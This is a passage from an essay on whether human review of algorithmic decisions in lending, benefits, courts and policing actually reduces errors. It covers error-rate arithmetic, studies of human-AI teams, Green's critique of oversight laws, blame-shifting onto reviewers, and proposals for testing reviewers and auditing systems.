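The more often a machine is right, the easier it is for a reviewer to introduce more errors than she corrects. Let *e* be the share of reviewed decisions that the machine got wrong, *c* the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that she makes wrong. Review reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

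If a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, a reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors fixes 30. If she also reverses 5% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds about 48 errors, and the total rises from 50 to about 68. At that correction rate, she reduces the total only if she reverses fewer than about 3.2% of the correct decisions.

The relevant measure is the machine's accuracy on the files reviewers see. In the fraud example, about 85% of the flags were wrong, so reviewers who see only flagged claims have many errors to fix and relatively few correct flags to overturn by mistake.

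In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to improve results when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was more accurate.

The court experiment is a partial exception. Its AI assistant was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements, but students using the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of them. For example, in checking whether the debt was recent enough, students alone were right 78% of the time, the assistant 87%, and students with the assistant 88%. These gains over the assistant could be due to chance. Each recommendation came with quotations that the students could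 check in seconds, which is probably why they did not make the results worse overall.

The assistant used GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes. That would not necessarily make the reviewers' job easier, because a reviewer who finds one error in 100 files has more reason to stop looking than one who finds ten. At some point, a court or lender would have to justify human review on grounds other than accuracy, such as having a person who can answer for the result.

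Replacing all the bail judges with the algorithm would have reduced misconduct on average, but would also have removed the 10% of judges who did better than it. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule about human discretion suits everyone. A lender could apply this by letting every reviewer correct factual mistakes, but only those with a good record depart from the score on questions of judgment. Good reviewers would be hard to identify, though, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

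### False security and misplaced blame

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does, while others call for human discretion or "meaningful" human input. Green found that none required anyone to test whether people could oversee a system before using it.

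Green argues that human review often fails to provide the protection it promises, because most research suggests that people are bad at judging algorithms, but that the promise still makes officials and the public more willing to accept a faulty system. Green thinks agencies should improve or stop using software that they do not trust to decide without frequent human corrections.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The judge's involvement made the score seem acceptable but did not resolve the court's doubts about its accuracy.

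HMRC's suspensions of child benefit fit this argument quite well, because the department could point to the staff who stopped the payments by hand. Michigan's case fits less well, because the state let software accuse people of fraud without any human check to reassure the public. Agencies are evidently willing to adopt bad systems even without human oversight, so abolishing the requirement would not by itself make them more careful.

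Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. People are bad at improving such predictions, but Marta's reviewer can compare two birth dates without predicting repayment better than the software does. Green also objects that review on request requires people to act after the harm has happened, and that many do not know how. This objection is harder to answer, and the calculation above supports it.

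In a 2019 article, Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator, such as a reviewer, can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Green describes an example from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched his picture. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who said that "What failed was a horrible investigation". The officers had investigated badly, but the chief's department had chosen the software, which by his own account was wrong 96% of the time.

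The same thing could happen to Tom, who confirmed the refusal of Marta's loan without seeing her letter. The records include his name but not that of whoever kept the letter from him. Article 22 makes the lender legally responsible for its decisions, whatever its employees do. This protects Marta's claim against the lender but does not stop the lender from disciplining Tom.

Blame can also shift from the reviewer to the algorithm, and in either case the person who chose the system is overlooked. Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. One explanation is that a judge risks less by releasing someone if she can blame the algorithm when things go wrong. An employee who is afraid to approve Marta's loan might likewise be more willing to do so if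 the software recommended approval.

### Better reviews, tested reviewers and audits

Two changes to the review process can help people notice errors. The reviewer can write down her own answer before she sees the software's, a method Green cites as promising. The software can also point to evidence that she can check, as the court's assistant did. Neither change helps if the relevant fact is missing from the file, so the applicant still needs a way to supply it.

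The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. But *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that people made fairer parole decisions when the AI's advice came with fairness explanations. The difference may be due to what was explained, since reasons for the software's high confidence can persuade a reviewer to agree, while a description of its likely biases tells her what to look for.

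Software can also withhold uncertain predictions to avoid misleading people. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong ones, but the clinicians missed more cases that needed attention. A fraud reviewer might likewise take a missing prediction as a sign that a claim is legitimate.

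Green also proposes testing the reviewers before an agency adopts a system. Researchers would first study ordinary people using it in a laboratory, where experiments are quick and cheap, and then study the officials who would use it at work. The agency would have to publish the results and its reasons for using the system, and get approval from the public or an elected body. It would then keep monitoring the officials, because their behaviour can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later returned to their old habits.

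A lender could run a smaller test by giving reviewers a mix of wrongly and correctly refused applications. The correct refusals are needed because a reviewer who approves everyone would catch every wrongful one. The test also has to be large enough to tell reviewers apart. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, which distinguishes her from someone who catches 30% of errors but not from someone who catches half.

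Even excellent reviewers can correct only the files they receive. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer. In the fraud example, the agency would still need to audit a random sample of cases to find missed fraud or a biased rule.

Drawing on an experiment, the Commission's EU Policy Lab reached a similar conclusion. Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends moving from individual reviewers to an integrated system that monitors outcomes and tells decision-makers how they have performed. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) propose that controllers should have to show that human intervention makes a real difference, both before they start using a system and for as long as they use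 it. They would do so in the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for risky processing. This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that chose the software, which also partly answers Elish.

Suppose an audit of the benefits agency finds that one faulty rule causes a third of the wrong flags. Correcting the rule spares 1,650 honest claimants, none of whom has to ask for a review. If reviewers then check the remaining 3,300 and recognise 60% of them as honest, 1,320 honest people stay flagged, compared with 1,980 if the agency relies on reviewers alone. Reviewers also no longer have to check the other 1,650 files.

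Auditors can use individual reviews to decide where to look. If 40 of the 149 people who win a review on request have the same problem with their wage records, the agency should search for everyone else who has it. This works only if somebody acts on the reversals, which did not happen under Robodebt. Auditors also find patterns more easily than isolated mistakes. An auditor who drew Marta's file might see an unpaid debt and a correctly calculated score, and would need her letter to know that the debt was not hers.
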